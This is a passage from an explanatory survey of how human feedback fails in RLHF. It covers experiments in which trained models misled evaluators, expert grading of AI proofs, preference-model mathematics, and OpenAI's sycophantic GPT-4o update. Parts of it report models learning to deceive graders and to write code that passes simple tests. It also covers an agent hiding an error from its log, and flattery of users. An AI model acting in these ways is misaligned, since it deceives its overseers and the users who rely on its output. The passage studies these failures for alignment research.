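Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. They used two tasks for which they had reliable answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. In the second, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

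Thirty-five evaluators, hired online and experienced in reading and question-answering, judged the answers. They had the passage and three minutes for each question, much less than it takes to read a 5,000-token passage carefully. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task without knowing which were which, and nobody saw the same question twice.

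The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One imitated people who had judged answers to this kind of question without a time limit. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare responses from two language models. They had too few human judgments for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

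The false-approval rates below cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase.

| Task and training reward | False approvals, before → after | All wrong verdicts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed human judgments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
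| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. Someone who saw only the approval figures would have concluded that the models had improved.

The reading task had two possible answers, so an evaluator who guessed would have been wrong about half the time. Lack of time can reduce people to guessing, but guessing does not explain an error rate of 58.5%. The evaluators' mistakes must have followed a pattern that training had found.

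Wen and colleagues looked for that pattern in the outputs. Before training, the reading model often defended wrong answers with arguments that contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable, in one case including statistics. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and some passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The program written for the same problem before training passed 58.3%, but would usually have failed an evaluator's first test.

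Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540). Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of them made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people don't account for the averages. As a control, the researchers trained models directly on correctness. Those models improved at the tasks, and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often.

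The programming result is weaker evidence than the reading results, because the researchers built the weakness into the reward themselves and did not train the programming model on human feedback. They designed the reward after a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The resulting formula imitates a hurried tester reasonably well. It correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

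The experiment is two years old and used small models, with about 7 billion parameters, so its percentages are weak evidence about current systems. It also did not vary the evaluators' skill, so it can't show whether experts with more time would have done better.

### How experts grade AI-written proofs

Some evidence on experts has since come from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems that researchers have solved but not yet published. Anyone could submit solutions to the first batch, in February 2026, and mathematicians discussed them informally online. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers found some of the submissions nearly impossible to vet.

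For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 referees, three for each of ten problems. The referees met for two days in June and graded 39 proofs from four AI systems. Two or three specialists read each proof without knowing which system had written it. They rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or a rejection. When referees were unsure how serious a mathematical gap was, the organisers told them to count the revision as minor if they would trust a competent colleague to repair it without a further review. At least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

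The referees repeatedly noticed that the proofs covered routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. Some proofs relied on "standard arguments" for a crucial claim, and others cited papers that did not contain the result. Anyone who takes thoroughness as a sign of correctness will misjudge such proofs. A grader who knows the field less well than these referees might not recognize which steps are hard.

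Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that the AI systems made mistakes no person who understood the words would make (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). An experienced referee knows where human authors tend to make mistakes, but that knowledge is less useful when the errors turn up in unusual places.

Even with specialists, some verdicts remained uncertain. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives scores as ranges, six or seven out of ten for the best system and four to five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because some proofs fell on the border between minor and major revisions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the referees' reports to build a test for automatic graders. It first excluded one system whose proofs contained many errors, which removed about a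 quarter of the 39 proofs. It then kept only the proofs that every referee had rated as essentially flawless or every referee had rated as needing major revisions. Sixteen proofs remained, 13 of them flawed. Nearly half of the proofs from the other three systems therefore had no verdict clear enough to serve as an answer key. That share is not a disagreement rate, because a proof that every referee considered slightly flawed was also dropped.

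These figures are not error rates, either. Wen and colleagues could compare each verdict with a reliable answer, but the First Proof verdicts are themselves the best answers available. If two referees accept the same plausible but false step, they agree and are both wrong. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) cites one automatic grader that agreed with human annotators on 95% of 250 responses and another that agreed with experts on over 90% of 100 proofs. Those numbers likewise measure accuracy only to the extent that the people were right.

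Experts can judge a proof more easily when someone points them to a possible error. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 possible errors in AI-written proofs, and two of the paper's authors, both with mathematical training, checked each one. They confirmed 26 and overturned three. In those three, the judge had compared the proof with a longer human one and wrongly marked it as missing a case that the statement did not require. The two experts could therefore reject a mistaken accusation, although reading an accusation first may also incline people to believe it. The 26 confirmations don't show how many errors the judge missed.

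### Papers and problems that had already passed review

Research papers are harder to grade than proofs because the evaluator must also judge whether the question matters, whether the experiments answer it, and whether the result is new. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to find the best possible evaluators. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave an AI agent each paper's research question, six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agent wrote.

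Both reviewers rejected the paper, giving it overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rating their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. They objected that the choice of data and experiments was unprincipled and that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias, since the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. The AI reviewers that the agent consulted over dozens of rounds also never accepted the papers, and they raised many of the same faults.

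This is good evidence that experts can recognise weak research when they know the question well. But the test was mild, because the papers were plainly poor and too badly written for the prose to hide their flaws. The study covers only two papers because the reviews took days of an expert's time.

Ordinary peer reviewers lack the time and expertise to judge every submission fully. Conference reviewers don't have to verify every line, and many review papers outside their own speciality. Kirgis and colleagues summarise two experiments, from 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again.

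This kind of inconsistency might be fairly harmless for training if it were random. Some evidence suggests that reviewers tend to notice different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The points raised by two human reviewers overlapped only 3.4% of the time. The scientists also judged 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers had raised to be correct, so the human reviewers had left out valid criticisms. Adding reviewers helps if each one misses different flaws, but low overlap doesn't prove that they do. Reviewers also choose what to mention, so two people who make different complaints may still miss the same flaw.

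The clearest measure of what experts miss comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems, and others checked them for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI reported at the time that a second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* put the known uncorrected errors at 2% and used 10% as a cautious estimate.

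Then, in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

The gap between 5% and 42% is too large to be due to chance, although the 42% may include errors less serious than those the first notice called fatal, and the earlier review covered only a sample. The second reviewers were experts looking for mistakes, and they seem to have missed most of them. Nobody had trained the problem writers to get mistakes past a reviewer, so the audit shows how much careful people overlook before any policy begins to exploit their oversights.

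When developers train a model on a wrong answer key, they also reward it for reproducing the error and penalise it for the correct solution.

### More output than reviewers can read

Evaluators who are skilled enough to judge AI output may still not have time to review all of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

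The company reached the target after ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and their total number had more than tripled. The number of reviewers had grown by half, so each one's load had doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

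The typical reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments per month throughout, while the number of approvals without any comment doubled. Reviewers at this company seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review.

This matters for a feedback scheme because an approval looks the same whether the reviewer studied the change for an hour or glanced at it. He and colleagues did not study a model that learned from these approvals. But if a developer had used them as training data, the share that reflected real scrutiny would have fallen as the number of approvals rose.

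The study found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The lighter reviews may have been good enough, but He and colleagues caution that these measures miss security problems, outages and code that becomes difficult to maintain, and that the label for AI-written code may be skewed towards safer changes. A flaw that no reviewer noticed isn't corrected until someone runs into it. The study also covers only one company, an unusually enthusiastic user of AI.

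### Where checking is easier than producing

Checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it, so the evidence so far may seem too pessimistic. Splitting a large number into its prime factors can take a computer a very long time, but anyone can confirm the result by multiplying the factors together. If most tasks were like this, evaluators could supervise systems much more capable than themselves.

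First Proof offers some support. The mathematicians who supplied the problems estimated that their own solutions had taken one pair several days, a group of three four to five weeks, and another pair four to five months. Thirty referees checked 39 proofs in two days, which is at most 60 working days, or about a day and a half per proof. For the harder problems, checking a proof took a small fraction of the effort of finding one.

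The comparison changes when a machine produces the proofs. Each AI system had 24 hours for all ten problems, and specialists then spent about 15 working days checking its proofs. Checking took less effort than human discovery but much longer than AI production. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the organisers designed the next round, a third batch that appeared in October 2026, to include the burden of reading an incorrect proof in the evaluation.

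The difficulty of evaluation also depends on the verdict. A referee can reject a proof after finding one false step, which they can then show to others, but must be satisfied with every step to accept it. This explains why experts can quickly confirm flagged errors, while a set of problems can pass expert review with hundreds of checks and still contain many mistakes. Checking has the largest advantage over producing after someone has found the flaw.

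How much work a checker must do depends on what the output contains. A proof that spells out every inference can be long, but following it requires little invention, and a computer can check it if it is written in a fully formal language. If a proof skips its hardest step, the referee must supply the missing argument, which may be most of the original problem. The First Proof referees reported this kind of omission. An answer without a derivation is even harder to check. Many FrontierMath answers are single numbers or formulas, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. A reviewer who has only the answer must solve the problem again unless there is an independent way to test it.

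Code falls in between. Running a program on a known input is easy and often exposes an error, so tests are a common source of reward. But the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment had ten minutes to run as many tests as they wanted, and they still approved nearly half of the wrong programs the trained model produced. They tested the cases they thought of, and the model had learned to write programs that pass simple tests.

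## When the evaluator cannot state a reward as a number

An evaluator who knows everything about the three bug fixes, including the vulnerability in run A, may still not know how many points run B deserves. In Lang and Forré's notation, the evaluator knows the feature strengths λ(ξ) but has no direct access to the weights in R.

### Answers formed at the moment of asking

This difficulty may arise because the person has weights but can't inspect them, much as most people speak their language correctly but can't list its rules. In that case, a designer can hope to recover the weights from what the person does. Or the person may have no settled weights and may put an answer together when asked. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) cites the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic for the view that people can form preferences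 while being asked for them.

In their best-known gambling experiments, published in 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people one bet with a high chance of a modest prize and another with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. They could see the odds and prizes, so missing information doesn't explain the reversal. An evaluator might likewise choose the simpler of two bug fixes but give the faster one a higher score, and learning more about the code would not settle whether to train on the choice or the score.

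*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on a related idea from survey research, the "non-attitude". The political scientist Philip Converse found in the 1960s that many people who answered the same policy question in successive surveys changed their answers almost as if at random. Such answers don't predict what people do, don't fit their related opinions and don't last. The paper focuses on open-ended or value-laden judgments, and accepts that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. On this view, an evaluator would have a stable preference for a program that works over one that crashes, but might not have one between a faster program and a simpler one.

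Random answers make a preference look weaker than it is. If half the evaluators pick fix A over fix B 73% of the time and the other half have no view and guess, A wins 61.5% of the comparisons. The Boltzmann model then infers a gap of 0.47 instead of 1, just as it would if everyone had a mild preference. The wording or layout of a question can be more harmful, because it may push everyone's answers in the same direction. If a form lists speed first and this makes people attend to speed, more data will only make the designer more confident in a weight that is too high.

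### What each form of feedback reveals

Because people struggle to give a number, designers infer values from things people find easier to do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that many kinds of feedback can be treated as a choice from a set of options. The designer must specify the options and a "grounding", a rule that maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. The Boltzmann model then extends to any number of options, where the probability of choosing one is e^(β × its value) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options.

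The table gives the conclusion that follows if the person always picks the best option.

| Feedback | Options | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The chosen one is worth at least as much as the other |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | The demonstrated one is worth at least as much as any of them |
| Correction | Every correction the person could have made | The corrected trajectory is worth at least as much as the other corrections would have produced |
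| Switching off | Stop the agent or let it continue | Stopping is worth at least as much as what the agent was about to do |
| Approval or disapproval | Approve or disapprove | An approved trajectory is worth at least as much as the person expected |

With a comparison, the designer knows exactly which options the person saw. A demonstration can reveal more, because it is treated as preferred to every alternative, but the designer has to guess what the alternatives were. Suppose a programmer demonstrates a slow bug fix because she has never heard of a faster library. If the designer assumes that she considered the library and rejected it, the designer will infer too low a weight for speed.

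Feedback also gives no information about a feature that is the same in every option. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must reach a goal without crossing a rug. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, their answer shows something about the rug but nothing about the goal. A demonstration shows that the goal matters, because the person could have gone elsewhere. Similarly, when a user stops a coding agent before it deletes a database, the choice shows what they think of the deletion. It doesn't show whether the agent's earlier work was any good, because that work is the same whether or not they stop the agent.

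People don't use ratings as an absolute scale. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded and punished an agent according to how well it did relative to their expectations. Suppose one user expects a fix worth 5 and gets one worth 4, while another expects 1 and gets 2. With β = 1, the first user approves 27% of the time and the second 73% of the time. A designer who reads approval as a score will conclude that the worse fix is better. Expectations may also rise as the agent improves, so the same work may get less approval in a later round.

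People also react without intending to teach anything. Cursor uses one such reaction, whether an edit stays in the codebase. Facial expressions are another. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people as they watched a simulated taxi. The taxi gained 6 points for a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car, and the viewers' pay depended on its score. The viewers knew the researchers were recording their reactions, but not why.

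Six of the researchers then watched the films next to a version of the game with disguised objects and tried to rank the three objects by value. Their average rank correlation was 0.209, which means they put about 60% of pairs in the right order. Guessing would get 50%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The best of the six got about 78% right, and the worst did worse than chance. Cui and colleagues report that a neural network trained on the films could rank the events, and that an agent improved its policy from live reactions. But a smile can express satisfaction or frustration, and a reaction may come before or after the event that caused it. The researchers expect such signals to carry less information than deliberate feedback given over the same time, though they require no extra effort from the person.

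A designer can combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative at the start, and comparisons were better for later refinement. Jeon and colleagues also suggest learning from the kind of feedback a person chooses to give, since someone who switches a robot off has decided that a correction would not be enough.

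Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent given the person's values. A misunderstanding that affects several of them breaks this assumption. An evaluator who misses a vulnerability may prefer the flawed code, approve it, leave it uncorrected and write the same flaw into a demonstration, and the designer would then count one mistake as four independent pieces of evidence.

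### Four stories for Alice

Lang and Forré show how little feedback a designer needs if the person can give scores and the designer knows the relevant features. In their example, someone wants to write stories for a child, Alice. Children in the example care about exactly four features: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Alice reads four stories and scores them −3, 1, 0 and 4.

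The first story contains one unit of rule-breaking and one of moral lessons, so the weights of these two features must add up to −3. Writing r, n, s and m for the four weights, the scores give four equations:

r + m = −3
n + m = 1
s + m = 0
3n + 2m = 4

The second equation gives n = 1 − m. Substituting this into the last equation gives 3 − m = 4, so m = −1. The other weights are then n = 2, s = 1 and r = −2, and Alice's reward object is (−2, 2, 1, −1). She likes non-linear and scary stories and dislikes rule-breaking and moral lessons. Lang and Forré get the same result by inverting the matrix of feature strengths. The designer can now calculate the value of any story whose features are known, even though Alice never stated a weight.

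The method depends on Alice's scores being exact. If she gives the second story 1.5 instead of 1, the same equations produce the weights (−3.5, 1, −0.5, 0.5). That half point changes her inferred dislike of moral lessons to a liking, and her inferred liking for scary stories to a dislike. A person who makes up scores on the spot could easily vary by that much. Scoring more stories, especially ones that vary a single feature, would make each weight less dependent on any one score.

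Lang and Forré solve the example only for scores. The calculation here extends it to the case where Alice compares stories instead of scoring them. Her choices then determine the differences between the four scores but not their level. The weights (−3, 1, 0, 1) raise every score by 1, so they predict the same choices as her true weights.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear | Scary | Moral lessons | Value with (−2, 2, 1, −1) | Value with (−3, 1, 0, 1) |
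|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 5, never shown | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Story 5 is story 2 without the moral lesson. Alice would prefer story 5, but the alternative weights give story 2 a higher score. A writer who used these weights would keep adding morals that Alice dislikes, and more comparisons among the first four stories would never reveal the mistake.

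The two sets of weights differ by (−1, −1, −1, 2). Adding this difference changes a story's value by twice its moral content minus the sum of its other three features. The change is 1 for each of the first four stories, so it cancels in every comparison between them, but it is −1 for story 5.

Comparing one more pair of stories would be enough to identify Alice's true weights. If she compares story 5 with story 2 often enough to show that she picks story 5 in 73% of the comparisons, only her true weights fit. Comparing any of the four stories with no story at all would also work, provided that the option of no story counts as having none of the features and is therefore worth 0.

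### When the missing constant does no harm

The constant left over from ideal comparisons was harmless because the evaluator had compared every possible trajectory. Alice compared only four stories, and the weights that raised those four scores equally changed the score of a story outside the set by a different amount.

Lang and Forré identify a second condition that makes the constant harmless. The feature strengths of every trajectory must add up to the same nonzero total, and the believed strengths of every observation must also add up to a constant nonzero total. The designer must also have no prior reason to rule out adding the same amount to every weight. Such an addition can then account for the unknown constant in the scores, and it changes the value of every trajectory equally. If the feedback would otherwise have determined the return function completely, only a harmless constant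 remains unknown. Alice's stories violate the condition because their totals are 2, 2, 2 and 5.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding 1 to every step's reward doesn't change how runs rank if they all have the same number of steps, because every run's total rises by the same amount. If the agent can decide when to stop, the addition raises the totals of long runs more, which can make them rank above short ones.

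In the coding example, runs A, B and C all fixed the bug, so a designer cannot learn how much a fix is worth by comparing them. Suppose a run D leaves the bug in place but gains 2 units of speed and 1 of simplicity. With the true weight of 3 for fixing the bug, B is worth 4 and D is worth 3. With a weight of 0, which fits the earlier comparisons equally well, B is worth 1 and D is still worth 3, so D wrongly ranks above B. The designer should therefore include some failed fixes among the runs that evaluators compare.

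### What choices cannot settle

All these calculations assume the Boltzmann model. Jeon and colleagues justify it by arguing that, among models of a person whose choices are on average within a fixed distance of the best option, it adds the fewest further assumptions. Real people may depart from the best option in other ways, and their choices alone don't show which model is right.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that any behaviour fits many combinations of what a person values and how the person turns those values into actions. For example, someone who chooses A over B 73% of the time could have β = 1, with A worth 1 more to them than B. They could also have β = −1, which means they tend to pick the option they value less, with A worth 1 less to them than B.

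Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One of these is that the person is perfectly rational and has the sole goal of doing whatever they in fact do. The designer therefore has to add an assumption about how people err, and cannot get it by observing more of their behaviour.

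Reward learning may still be possible despite this result, since people infer one another's wishes by relying on shared assumptions. One such assumption is that evaluators pick the better option more often than the worse one. Few would dispute this for bug fixes, but it is less safe to assume for an app that people keep opening even though they wish they didn't.

### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

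Even evaluators who choose well may judge by a different standard from the one the designer has in mind. When evaluators compare short pieces of a longer run, the usual model assumes that they judge each piece by its total reward, or "partial return". *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people instead consider regret, meaning how far each decision fell short of the best one available.

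Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move and earns 50 points for reaching its goal, which is ten moves away. One clip shows it moving two steps towards the goal, and another shows it moving two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that evaluators will split evenly. After the first clip, the van can still earn 42 points, for a total of 40, which is the best possible. After the second, it can earn only 38, for a total of 36. The regrets are therefore 0 and 4, and with β = 1 the regret model predicts that 98% of choices will favour the first clip.

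In the 2022 paper, the regret model described people's choices better than partial return did and produced better reward functions. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people choose by regret but the designer assumes partial return. The fitted "reward" for each step is then minus its regret, which is 0 for the best step and negative for any other. If these values are exact, the best route still has the highest total.

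But the missing constant can make the mistake serious. Comparisons between clips of equal length don't show whether every step should receive an extra 2 points. If the fitted reward happens to include them, the direct route earns 20 points in ten moves. A van that shuttles back and forth gains 4 points and loses 2 to regret on every pair of moves, so it can collect points forever without arriving.

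The distinction between partial return and regret matters most for agents that take many steps. The two are largely equivalent when evaluators compare complete, single responses from a language model.

A judgment about a decision also depends on who will carry out the rest of the plan. Dandekar and colleagues describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but if the evaluator prefers it, the trained car may imitate that route imperfectly and drive off the edge.

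In this model, people judge each action by what they expect the agent to do next, given its abilities. The ideal belief about the agent's future behaviour is one that leads to the best policy the training can produce, which is usually not perfect. If evaluators could give unlimited comparisons without error and the agent could learn any policy, evaluators would do best to assume it will behave perfectly. With limited data or a weaker agent, that assumption can be harmful, and it often was in simulations.

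Dandekar and colleagues also ran a study with people and found that changing participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. Two evaluators may therefore agree about everything in two clips and about what matters, yet disagree about which clip is better. A designer could tell evaluators how capable the agent is likely to be after training, but would first have to predict that capability.

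### Many evaluators treated as one

Most developers also pool the answers of many people and fit a single reward model to them. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell show in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when answers are pooled this way, standard methods rank options by a voting rule called the Borda count, which depends on how often an option beats the alternatives. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average value.

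Suppose 60% of evaluators value a new program interface 3 points more than the old one. The other 40% use screen readers and value the old interface 10 points more. With β = 1, the first group picks the new interface 95% of the time and the second almost never does, so the new interface wins 57% of all comparisons. The fitted model therefore scores it 0.29 points higher, although its average value across all evaluators is 2.2 points lower. The strength of the screen-reader users' preference has little effect on the fit because they would choose the old interface almost every time even if they preferred it somewhat less.

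Comparing averages assumes that a point means the same for everyone. The Boltzmann model puts evaluators on a common scale only by assuming they are all equally consistent, so a more decisive person is taken to care more. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of values for each option instead of a single value. A wide range can be a sign to the designer that something unrecorded, such as who is answering, affects the judgments.

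When 73% of answers favor A over B, asking each person the same question twice can help explain why. If each person wavers as the Boltzmann model assumes, and the two answers are independent, people will repeat their first answer about 61% of the time. If 73% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, everyone will repeat their first answer. A repeat rate near 61% therefore suggests a modest preference, while a rate near 100% suggests a disagreement that no single score can represent.

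### Teaching people to fit the model

Designers could also change how people answer, so that their answers fit the preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simulated delivery vehicle like the van above. They taught participants how many points each event was worth, then asked them to compare short paths. They steered some participants towards judging by partial return and others towards judging by regret, and did not steer a control group.

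In one experiment, researchers showed people the partial return or regret of each path. This is only possible if the designer already knows the reward, so the experiment tested whether people can be influenced at all. In others, the researchers taught people to calculate the quantity themselves or changed the question. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to encourage people to judge by partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" by regret. They asked the control group, "Which path do you prefer?"

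| Intervention | Target | Did choices fit the target better? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity displayed | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same task | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No clear difference | Yes |
| Question reworded | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Yes |
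| | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

The display experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the others had only nine or ten. The researchers judged the last column by how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour, without a significance test. They conclude that all the training methods improved the learned reward, but in their own results one made it worse. They attribute this failure to how difficult it is to identify a reward from partial returns. So people can follow the designer's model closely and still provide comparisons that don't determine the reward.

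Regret training may have failed to transfer to a new task because participants had to learn a demanding calculation and then a second game. They reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on partial return. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people already judged largely by regret. In another experiment, with random events, rewording the question did not significantly shift people towards the intended model, and one wording moved them towards a different model.

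These experiments show that a designer can change how people apply values they already know. The participants had learned the point values before they made any comparisons, so the training could not change what the paths were worth. But if an evaluator has no settled view about speed and simplicity, asking about "immediate outcomes" may help create the preference that the designer then records. A good fit to the model would not show that the preference existed before the question was asked.

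### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A user who presses the thumbs-up button in a chat program is judging, roughly, whether the immediate outcome is good. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, both published by OpenAI in 2025, describe what can go wrong. On 25 April that year, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

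OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company noted can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The users who gave these ratings could read the whole reply. Some may have mistaken flattery for an accurate assessment of their ideas. Others may have known they were being flattered and enjoyed it. Their approval could have sincerely reflected how the reply felt but still been a poor guide to whether they wanted an assistant that flattered them every day. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the designer had grounded the rating wrongly, by treating approval of one reply as approval of a lasting pattern of behaviour.

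OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, and the company published no experiment that separated their effects. Before release, automated evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it released the update because of the favourable results.

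## Giving the evaluator more information and help in judging

The evaluator would have preferred run A even after reading its code, but might have changed the verdict if a colleague had pointed out the vulnerability. In Lang and Forré's notation, giving the evaluator more information changes the observation o, while helping them judge it changes the beliefs ε(o) they form from it. Either kind of help can be insufficient alone, because a longer log is of little use to someone who can't follow code, and even an expert can't assess a command that wasn't recorded.

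### Fuller logs

In the CUDA example, training favoured hiding an error because a silent log could also come from an agent that had stopped after installing the drivers. If the operating system records every command, a silent log that contains an installation attempt can only mean that the installation failed and the agent hid the error. With r = 1, the evaluator then values hiding at −5, its true value, and an openly logged failure at −4, so training no longer favours hiding. This assumes that the agent can't edit the log.

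On longer tasks, a complete record is easy to store but slow to read. A team could have evaluators check the complete record behind a random share *a* of the silent logs. Assume they report values as numbers and give a 50% probability to a hidden failure when they see only the silent log. A hidden failure then looks worth −2 if nobody checks it and −5 if somebody does, or −2 − 3*a* on average. The average is below −4 only if evaluators check more than two-thirds of the silent logs. If they mind the hiding more, with *r* = 3, the values become −3 and −7, and checking just over a quarter of the logs is enough.

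### Asking the model about hidden facts

An evaluator could also ask the agent whether the installation failed. The agent's internal computations may contain the answer even if the log does not. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center explained why it is hard to train a model to answer truthfully.

In one example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch the vault through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. People choose the actions whose forecast looks best. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, and the forecast would look just as good. To forecast the video accurately, the predictor probably has to represent the theft somewhere in its computations. The designer therefore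 wants to train a second part, the reporter, to read those computations and answer "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

The designer can train the reporter on cases where people are confident of the answer, but two different reporters would do well on them. A "direct translator" finds what the predictor has computed about the diamond and reports it. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. In the notation used here, the translator reports λ(ξ) and the simulator reports ε(o). Their answers differ only when the camera has fooled people, which is when the designer needs the truth.

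Mistakes in the training answers make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose the designer collects 1,000 cases and the camera fooled people in 10 of them. The human simulator matches all 1,000 answers, while the direct translator matches 990. If the designer manages to remove the 10 bad cases, both reporters match all the remaining answers and training favours neither.

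The answers alone can't distinguish a reporter that looks up facts from one that simulates a person. One idea is to penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that looking up a fact is simpler than simulating a person. But the predictor may represent the vault in terms that have no short translation into "diamond", and it may already contain a good model of how people think. Christiano, Cotra and Xu rejected any method if they could describe a plausible case where it would fail, and they knew of none that passed this test. A method that fails in an imagined case could still work on real networks, but the vault example shows why a perfect record on questions people can check is weak evidence of honesty on the rest.

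### Feedback after the consequences

Sometimes an evaluator can get missing information just by waiting. A customer who has bought a television, for example, soon finds out whether it has the promised resolution. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation" (*RLHS*), in which evaluators judge an AI adviser after seeing the simulated consequences of its advice.

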